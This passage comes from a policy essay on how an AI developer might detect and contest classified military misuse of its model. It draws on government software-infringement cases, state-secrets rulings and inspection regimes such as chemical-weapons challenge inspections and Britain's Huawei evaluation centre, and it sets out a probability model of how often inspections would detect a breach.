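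4DD had asked for more than $5 billion and won $12,683,065.86. In July 2026, the Federal Circuit set aside part of the judgment in *4DD Holdings, LLC v. United States* (2026). The trial judge had assumed that the parties, negotiating a price in 2013, would have known that the Department would cancel the project, which nobody could have foreseen. The appeals court also held that a company can't collect extra damages from the government for willful infringement. The new award could be higher or lower, and the trial court does not appear to have set it by early December.

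### Apptricity's settlement with the Army

Apptricity, a Texas company, supplied software for an Army system that tracks troops and supplies. In 2009 an Army program director mentioned at a planning event that thousands of devices were using the software. TorrentFreak's *U.S. Government Caught Pirating Military Software, Settles For $50 Million* reports that this was how the company learned of unlicensed copies on 93 servers and more than 9,000 other devices. *U.S. govt. to pay $50mln over ‘military software piracy’* (2013) puts the discovery in 2012. The company may not have learned the full extent until then.

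Apptricity sought $224 million, Time reported, and settled for $50 million in 2013. At the license prices TorrentFreak gave, the copies would have cost about $171 million. Apptricity said in its announcement, reprinted as *U.S. Government Pays Apptricity $50M For Copyright Infringement*, that the deal included licenses for future use, so only part of the money was for past copying. A Justice Department spokeswoman confirmed the agreement but gave no details. No court ruled on the number of copies, and the figures are Apptricity's own.

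Apptricity recovered a much larger share of its claim than Bitmanagement or 4DD, probably in part because the Army still wanted its software, whereas the Defense Department had abandoned 4DD's TETRA. Other vendors may never complain in public. Breaking Defense's *Army Borrowed Logistics Software, Pays $50M to Apptricity* (2013) said that companies whose only customer is the Pentagon are understandably afraid of annoying it.

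Vendors can also discover copying through technical support. CiyaSoft delivered software to the Army in 2010, then noticed several registrations under one product number and requests for help from people who had never registered. According to Norton Rose Fulbright's *Software licensors as government contractors*, the company wrote to the Army about this three years later. The Army replied that a preliminary review had found nobody using the software.

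### Counting copies and judging purposes

These vendors learned of the extra copies from a customer's emails, a remark at an event or their own support desk, and none appears to have discovered them through a formal audit. A developer with a model in a secret program can't expect to hear much about the model's use at a planning event. Support requests would still help if the customer sent them to the developer rather than to a prime contractor.

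The vendors also had a fairly easy question to answer, since an auditor can count the computers that have a program installed and compare the total with the number on the license. A count of phone searches can't show whether any of them broke a ban on domestic surveillance, because that depends on the purpose of the search.

An auditor could answer some of an AI developer's questions by counting how many copies of a model exist, checking whether a classifier is running on all of them, and listing which offices have accounts. The answers would at least show where to look for surveillance. But the 4DD case shows the risk of relying on the customer for even these simple facts.

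Bitmanagement and 4DD dealt mostly with unclassified systems, though the Navy's virtual tour was open only to people with a government access card or special permission. The agencies still refused to let the software communicate with its vendor. A developer should expect at least as much resistance on a classified network.

### What a vendor can sue for

A vendor whose software the government copies without permission can sue only in the Court of Federal Claims, under 28 U.S.C. 1498(b). The vendor doesn't need its own contract with the government, which helps a developer that sells through a prime contractor. For a breach of contract, a vendor normally files a claim with the agency's contracting officer under the Contract Disputes Act and can then appeal to the same court. The Act mainly covers companies that have a contract with the government, and it may not cover prototype agreements like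 those the Department signed with AI developers in 2025.

Neither route is likely to stop a forbidden use. In its 2025 ruling, the Federal Circuit described infringement by the government as taking "essentially a compulsory, non-exclusive license". An agency that copies software without permission therefore gets a license and pays an amount the court sets. GSA's clause allows an injunction (a court order to stop doing something) only where a statute explicitly provides for one.

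The vendor usually can't cut off the agency's access either. Under GSA's clause, a vendor that believes the agency has broken the license must keep supplying the software while it pursues its claim. Trope writes in *When Deft Hands Are Needed* that the Department's standard disputes clause has a similar effect. He adds that commercial customers seldom require suppliers to keep working during a dispute, and that a supplier that stopped would probably be in serious breach itself. Stopping would also damage the performance record that officials consult when they award contracts. OpenAI's right to terminate its agreement over a violation may be subject to the same duty.

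Money is a reasonable remedy for extra copies of software because the vendor was willing to sell them, but a developer that forbids mass surveillance doesn't want to sell that use at any price. If a unit ran 50,000 forbidden prompts and a court valued them at the normal rate of two cents each, the developer would receive $1,000. The developer could argue that it would have demanded far more, but in both software cases the trial court thought the government had the stronger bargaining position. The award would also include nothing for the people under surveillance.

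A developer may not be able to solve this by writing a large penalty into the contract, because GSA's clause cancels any license term that would commit the government to future fees or penalties in violation of the Anti-Deficiency Act. That law bars the government from promising money that Congress hasn't provided.

A developer might also struggle to show that a forbidden prompt infringes its copyright. Bitmanagement could show that the Navy had made copies it had no right to make, but a military unit may be misusing a copy it has paid for. The developer would have a better argument if the contract made the usage limits a condition of the license. Even then, it is unsettled whether copyright protects a model's weights.

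Still, the threat of a large bill gets officials' attention, and a lawsuit can force an agency to hand over evidence. 4DD learned about the deletions only because it sued and could demand documents and question officials under oath. An AI developer might value such evidence more than the damages, but the government can withhold it if it is a state secret.

### When the evidence is a state secret

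In January 1991 the Navy canceled a $4.8 billion contract with General Dynamics and McDonnell Douglas for the A-12, a stealth aircraft that was almost two years behind schedule. It then demanded that the companies return about $1.35 billion. The companies said their delay was excusable because the government had withheld what it already knew about building stealth aircraft.

To prove this, they needed information about two secret Air Force planes. The government approved ten members of their litigation team for access, four of them for even the most sensitive material. But during a deposition in March 1993, a former Navy official revealed secrets that neither side's team was authorized to know. Copies of the transcript circulated for a month before security officials noticed. After another such disclosure in July, the Air Force warned that even innocuous questions could reveal secret programs,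 and the trial court ended that part of the inquiry.

In *General Dynamics Corp. v. United States* (2011), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously ruled for neither side. The companies kept the $1.35 billion but couldn't collect the $1.2 billion that a lower court had once awarded them. The Court reasoned that both sides must have known secrecy might prevent judges from resolving their disputes, so it left them with the money and property they already held. It called this an "option of last resort". The rule applies only where secrecy blocks a valid defense, and where both sides have enough evidence for a trial but too much remains hidden for a reliable judgment.

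A developer alleging a breach in a secret program might not get that far. If the company in the hypothetical case sued over the search of Ohio phones in program B, a judge following an older Supreme Court ruling, *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), would exclude the secret evidence and continue the trial without it. The company would lose the log and most of its engineer's testimony. It might have only an approved sentence saying a question had arisen about surveillance, which wouldn't prove a breach.

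The developer would do better with an unclassified email in which an officer admitted tracking Americans. The government could reply that the officer was looking for a foreign agent and that the proof is secret. A judge could well dismiss the claim then, because the Court in *General Dynamics* thought it unrealistic to hear a claim while blocking the defense to it. That case doesn't settle this one, since it involved a contractor's defense rather than the government's. If the program's existence is secret, the suit might fail at the start. The Court has refused to hear disputes over secret spying contracts since 1876, and it relied on those cases in *General Dynamics*.

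Leaving the parties where they stood would also be worse for the developer than it was for the A-12 companies, which had already received the disputed money. The government would already have a working copy of the model, and the developer would have only the payments it had received so far. The developer might get neither an order to stop the search nor compensation for it.

The ruling could help a developer that withheld its next model because of the breach. If the government sued to recover an advance payment, and the developer's defense depended on state secrets, the court might let the developer keep the money. But the developer would first need enough unprivileged evidence to make a plausible case, and its cleared employees probably couldn't supply it. It would also risk future work. The Court expected defense contractors to avoid frivolous claims for fear of losing the next big contract,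 although Trope notes that the Department usually still welcomes bids from companies whose contracts it has terminated.

The Court suggested that companies plan for this risk when they negotiate, for example by changing the size and timing of payments. An AI developer could ask for payment in advance and license each model for a short period, so that it could end the arrangement without a judge's help.

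## What a workable inspection clause would need and how much it could detect

A developer that wants to inspect classified use of its model has to settle the terms of inspection before it signs the contract, because a court is unlikely to supply them later. Governments have had to allow inspections of secret work in other fields, including chemical weapons, foreign-owned defense contractors and phone networks built with Chinese equipment. None of those arrangements lets a supplier inspect a military customer, but an AI inspection clause could borrow from all of them.

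### Managed access at suspected chemical weapons sites

The Chemical Weapons Convention lets one member state demand an inspection of a site in another, under rules set out in *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*. International inspectors carry it out, and none of them may come from either state. The accusing state may send an observer, whom the inspectors keep informed, but the host decides how much of the site the observer sees.

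A suspected site may also hold military secrets unrelated to chemical weapons. The host can protect them through managed access, which means negotiating what the inspectors see. It may remove papers from offices, cover equipment and log off computers. It may restrict laboratory tests to checking whether a sample contains listed chemicals or their breakdown products, so the inspectors don't learn what else the plant makes. It may also limit the inspectors to a set number or percentage of the buildings, but they choose which ones.

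A host that withholds something must make every reasonable effort to show another way that the withheld item is unrelated to the suspected breach, for example by lifting part of a cover or letting an inspector look in from the doorway. The host may not invoke national security to conceal a violation.

The host learns the location at least 12 hours before the inspectors reach the country, and may take up to 108 hours after they arrive to let them into the site. Meanwhile, it must record the vehicles that leave. The inspectors may not search people leaving the site. That limit would matter more for prompt logs than it does for a chemical plant, because someone could carry out a drive full of logs in a pocket.

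The inspectors report their factual findings and put sensitive details in an appendix that stays with the treaty organization's staff. The host sees a draft and can ask the staff to remove unrelated secrets, but the staff decide whether to do so. The inspectors must also report how much access they received and whether it was enough for the inspection.

These rules look well designed, but no state appears ever to have requested such an inspection, so their ability to detect violations is untested. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Greengarden, 2020) called a request "uncharted territory" two years after a gas attack killed about 43 people in the Syrian town of Douma. A state that requests an inspection has to openly accuse another government. A developer that had to accuse its customer before it could inspect would probably hesitate too.

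### Cleared directors at foreign-owned contractors

When a foreign company owns an American defense contractor, somebody has to supervise the classified work without telling the owner about it. DCSA, the agency that clears companies, uses two main kinds of agreement. Under a special security agreement, the owner keeps a minority of the board seats and, according to DCSA's *Mitigation Agreements*, a "direct voice in the business management of the company", but has no access to classified information. Under a proxy agreement, the owner hands its votes to cleared US citizens whom the government has approved. Federal regulations (eCFR) allow these proxy holders to act independently of the owner, although the agreement may require the owner's consent to a merger, a bankruptcy filing or the sale of the company.

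Under both agreements, cleared directors sit on a government security committee, which must ensure that security violations are investigated promptly. Every year, its chair reports any failures to comply, including accidental ones, to the government. *The Corporate Governance of National Security* (Verstein, 2018) found that the owner's representatives may not see classified information, even if they need it to understand the company's business risks. Verstein counted almost 400 companies with such arrangements, 76 of which had proxy holders.

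The government must also approve the removal of an outside director, the term for a government-approved board member under a special security agreement. A former senior official told Verstein that he or she knew of no removals in five years. *Navigating Foreign Ownership Mitigation in the Commercial Space Era* (Brower and Capito, 2025) describes, from the companies' side, how hard it is to remove "problematic" outside directors who may complain to the government about improper control. An inspector who might have to report unwelcome findings would want similar protection from removal.

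The results are mixed. In one comparison that Verstein cites, 19 percent of companies with foreign owners earned a "commendable" security rating, against 17 percent across the defense industry, though the figures come from different years. In another, 1.7 percent of companies under foreign influence had poor ratings, against 0.7 percent of the rest. He points out that the government watches these companies more closely than others, so the special boards may have contributed little to any good results.

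The government also missed some conflicts of interest. The Government Accountability Office's (GAO) *Industrial Security* (2005) found that oversight depended on contractors to report their own foreign deals. As Verstein recounts, GAO discovered one proxy holder whose consulting company did substantial business with the foreign investor. Another had become the contractor's chief executive, at almost six times his pay as a proxy holder, and kept both jobs even after the government found out. According to GAO's *Protecting Classified Information* (2018), the oversight agency had since become better at identifying foreign influence but said it was short of resources.

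An AI developer could give a similar committee of cleared directors the power to act on classified findings. But it could not copy the existing agreements unchanged, because they direct outside directors to act in the US national interest and are written to override their usual duties to shareholders. Those terms make sense when the government is worried about a foreign owner. A developer checking on the government would need directors who hold clearances but owe their loyalty to the company, and the government could still revoke those clearances.

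### Britain's Huawei evaluation center

In November 2010 the Chinese equipment maker Huawei opened a center in Banbury, Oxfordshire, to look for security flaws in the products it sold to British phone networks. Huawei owned the center, but the staff needed the same level of vetting as members of the intelligence services. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, sponsored their clearances.

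Members of Parliament quoted in Information Age's *MPs unconvinced by Huawei’s cyber security unit, “the Cell”* were among those who doubted that Huawei's employees could judge Huawei's products. In 2014 the government added an oversight board, with the head of the cyber agency as chair and a Huawei executive as deputy. Every year, the government paid cleared auditors from Ernst & Young to check whether Huawei's headquarters was interfering with the center.

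Officials also had the final say over which products the center examined. In its *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021* (2021), the board complained that a contractual matter had limited their choice in practice and insisted that the NCSC must be able to decide "in its sole discretion".

The center normally sent its findings to the NCSC, the affected phone companies and Huawei at the same time. If a flaw was serious enough to matter nationally, the center could withhold the full details from Huawei until Britain had dealt with the danger. This happened in 2019, according to the board's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2020* (2020), so some employees of a Huawei subsidiary knew more about a flaw in Huawei's equipment than the engineers at headquarters did.

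The center, with about 40 staff, evaluated 42 products in 2019 and reported significantly more flaws than the year before. The code in one product was so poor that the NCSC made Huawei rewrite it. The agency did not think the Chinese government was behind the defects.

The board became less confident as the evidence accumulated. The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board 2016 Annual Report* (2016) described the risks as "sufficiently mitigated", but the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board 2017 Annual Report*, which covers work in 2017–18, offered "only limited assurance". The 2020 report was just as critical, yet every board member, including Huawei's representatives, agreed to it.

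The center had more trouble confirming that the code it examined was the code the phone networks were running. By the 2020 report, it had done so for eight product builds. It also had to study five versions of one 5G base station because Huawei had supplied different versions to four phone companies. An AI inspector could face the same problem if each secret program had its own modified copy of a model.

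Huawei fixed the specific flaws that the center reported in 2020, but the HCSEC Oversight Board saw no overall improvement in the company's engineering quality that year. By then the government had decided to remove Huawei from the country's 5G networks, because new US sanctions made the NCSC doubt that it could vouch for some future products. Phone companies have until the end of 2027 to remove its equipment, under the orders described in the UK government's *Huawei legal notices issued* (2022). The public also stopped seeing the center's findings. According to City AM's *Dorries blamed as Huawei watchdog report goes unpublished for two years*, a minister shelved the board's next report while the center kept working.

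Huawei accepted this scrutiny because it wanted to sell equipment in Britain. An AI developer would have less leverage, because it would be asking its own customer for inspection rights and the Department of Defense has other suppliers.

### What the clause would have to settle

The contract should identify the inspectors, by name or by position, and make reviewing how the AI is used part of the contracted work so that they have a need-to-know. It should require the Department to decide on each request for access to a compartment within a fixed time, say 60 days, and to record every refusal. The developer would need at least one substitute in case an inspector lost a clearance. It could also hire an outside auditor, as Britain did, to check that its sales staff weren't pressuring the inspectors.

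The inspectors need the prompts, the answers, a record of any files or software the model used, and the name of the office responsible. The customer should keep all this for at least a year and stop any routine deletion as soon as it receives notice of an inspection. The inspectors also need a way to check that each log is complete, such as typing a few harmless test prompts into each system and looking for them in the log a month later. They could also compare the installed model with the one the developer delivered, much as the Huawei center compared code.

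A good clause would provide for both regular inspections and inspections triggered when something looks wrong. Inspectors could draw a random sample of records every quarter, without anyone having to make an accusation. They could also read prompts that a classifier has flagged, and ask for a special inspection if they have a specific concern. The inspectors should always choose the records, because an office that chooses its own sample can leave out anything it doesn't want inspected.

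The report to the company could be very short, giving one of three unclassified findings that the two sides agreed on in advance: no breach found, possible breach, or breach. The inspector should also be allowed to report how much of the requested access the Department granted. If the Department refused seven requests out of ten, the company would learn something useful even if it heard nothing about the logs. The Department could take up to 20 days to check a draft for classified information but could not change the finding.

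For some programs, even a notice that says only "possible breach" may be secret. The clause should therefore name a cleared recipient with authority to act, such as the committee of cleared directors, and give the recipient a contractual reason to read a classified version of the notice.

The inspectors need protection from both the company and the Department. The company should need the committee's consent to dismiss or reassign an inspector. The Department should have to give a reason for removing one and promptly accept a qualified replacement. The contract should also state that asking questions under the clause is part of performing the contract, since the Department cited a question about use as evidence of Anthropic's hostility. No contract can take away the Department's legal power to exclude a supplier or revoke a clearance, but this provision would make it harder to present an ordinary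 question as a threat.

Finally, the developer needs remedies in proportion to the breach. For a single mistaken query, it might be entitled to a written explanation within 30 days. For repeated breaches, the Department might have to close the account responsible, or the developer might be allowed to withhold its next model. The contract would have to authorize these steps clearly, because a government supplier may otherwise have to keep working during a dispute.

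### Published proposals and the Department's likely objections

No developer, agency or research group appears to have published draft wording for a developer's right to inspect classified use of its model. The nearest public proposals don't include such a right. OpenAI has published no term that gives its cleared researchers access to the logs, and both the Senate committee's defense bill and the Banks–Gillibrand bill would leave the records and reports with the Department.

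The Department could reasonably object that someone who reads logs from many secret programs would be a valuable target for foreign spies and could also reveal something by accident. The developer could offer a separate inspector for each program, let them read the logs only on government premises, and limit what they report to the three agreed findings. These measures would reduce the risk, but they would also prevent anyone at the company from noticing a pattern across programs. The Department would probably still refuse inspection of the most secret programs, with good reason. A government inspector could check those programs against the developer's limits instead, which would be better than no check but would leave the developer relying on its customer.

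The objection that inspections cause delay is weaker if the inspectors read only old logs, though answering their questions would take some of the officers' time. The Chemical Weapons Convention limits an inspection to 84 hours unless the host agrees to more, and a contract could set a similar limit. The contract could also let a commander postpone a visit during an operation, provided the logs stay intact. To avoid holding up new models, the parties could agree on the clause once and apply it to every later release.

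The developer could ease the worry about a delayed veto by promising not to interrupt a running system over an inspector's findings and to use only the remedies in the contract. Officials might still point to Huawei, since Britain inspected the company for ten years and then decided to remove its equipment. US sanctions were the immediate cause, but years of bad reports probably contributed. A developer that found repeated breaches might well withdraw too, which would matter most if the Department depended on a single model.

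### An illustrative model of detection

Even a good clause could miss most breaches. A simple calculation helps to show why, although the numbers in it are illustrative and not estimates of any real program. Suppose that somebody is breaking a usage limit in one compartment. The chance that the company hears about it from an inspection is

f × [1 − (1 − v·r)^n] × s

Here f is the share of compartments open to the inspector, and v is the share of logged interactions in the affected compartment that break the limit. The inspector samples n interactions from that compartment, recognizes a breach on reading it with probability r, and is allowed to report a finding to the company with probability s.

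Suppose one interaction in 10,000 is a breach and the inspector recognizes half of the breaches that come up. Each sampled interaction then has a 1 in 20,000 chance of producing a finding, so an inspector who reads 20,000 of them has about a 63 percent chance of at least one finding. If the inspector can enter only three compartments out of ten and may report a finding only half the time, the company's chance of hearing about the breach falls to 0.3 × 0.63 × 0.5, or about 9 percent.

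A larger sample increases only the middle part of the formula, which can never exceed 1. The result therefore can't exceed f × s, which is 15 percent here, even if the inspector reads every log in the three open compartments and recognizes every breach. The table shows several variations on the starting case.

| Change from the starting case | Chance of a finding if the compartment is open | Chance that the company hears |
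|---|---|---|
| None | 63% | 9% |
| Sample of 40,000 | 86% | 13% |
| Sample of 100,000 | 99% | 15% |
| Findings reportable 90% of the time | 63% | 17% |
| Six compartments open out of ten | 63% | 19% |
| Nine compartments open, findings reportable 90% of the time | 63% | 51% |
| One breach per million interactions | 1% | 0.15% |

Large samples also take a long time to read. The inspector doesn't know which compartment has the breach, so she has to read 20,000 interactions in each of the three open compartments. At a minute each, that takes 1,000 hours, or about half a working year. Samples of 100,000 would take two and a half working years and raise the chance of detection by only about five percentage points. A developer would do better to use its bargaining power to open more compartments and agree on the wording of reports in advance.

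A classifier could save much of this reading. Suppose it flags 1 percent of all interactions and catches 80 percent of the breaches. About one flagged interaction in 125 would then be a breach, and an inspector who read 500 of them would have an 87 percent chance of a finding. The company's chance of hearing about a finding would still be only 13 percent, because the classifier doesn't give the inspector access to more compartments or make findings easier to report. The inspector should keep reading a small random sample as well, in case the classifier always misses one kind of breach.

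The formula leaves out false alarms. If the inspector wrongly suspects one innocent interaction in 1,000, a sample of 20,000 will produce about 20 false alarms and, on average, one real finding. She would have to question the unit before reporting anything, which is another reason for the clause to give her that right.

It also treats s as the same for every finding, but officials may be most reluctant to release the serious ones. The company could then hear about minor mistakes much more often than about a large surveillance program.

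### If the customer chooses the compartments

The calculation assumes that the affected compartment is as likely to be open as any other, which is true if the inspector picks three of the ten at random. If officials pick the compartments and know where the breach is, they can leave the affected one closed. The company's chance of hearing about the breach then falls from 9 percent to zero, even if the inspector reads every log in the open compartments.

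Officials can lower the chance of detection without trying to hide anything. They may not know about the breach and may prefer to open the less sensitive programs. If the breach is in a sensitive program with only a 5 percent chance of being open to the inspector, the company has a 1.6 percent chance of hearing about it, even though the inspector has seen three of the ten compartments.

The parties could adapt the treaty's rule that inspectors choose the buildings. An official would give every program a code number and seal the list, and the developer would then draw 30 percent of the numbers. It would learn nothing about the other programs except how many there were. If that count was also secret, the official could make the draw using a random number from the developer. Someone with access to every program, perhaps an inspector general, would have to confirm that the list was complete.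 The Department might still insist on leaving out its most secret programs, and the developer could not then find a breach in them.

Drawing a new sample of compartments each year would make lasting breaches considerably easier to detect. If the inspector opened three of the ten compartments each year, the chance of opening the affected one at least once in three years would be 66 percent. The company's chance of hearing about the breach would rise from 9 percent to about 26 percent if officials made a new decision each year about whether to release a finding, or to 23 percent if they made the same decision every time.
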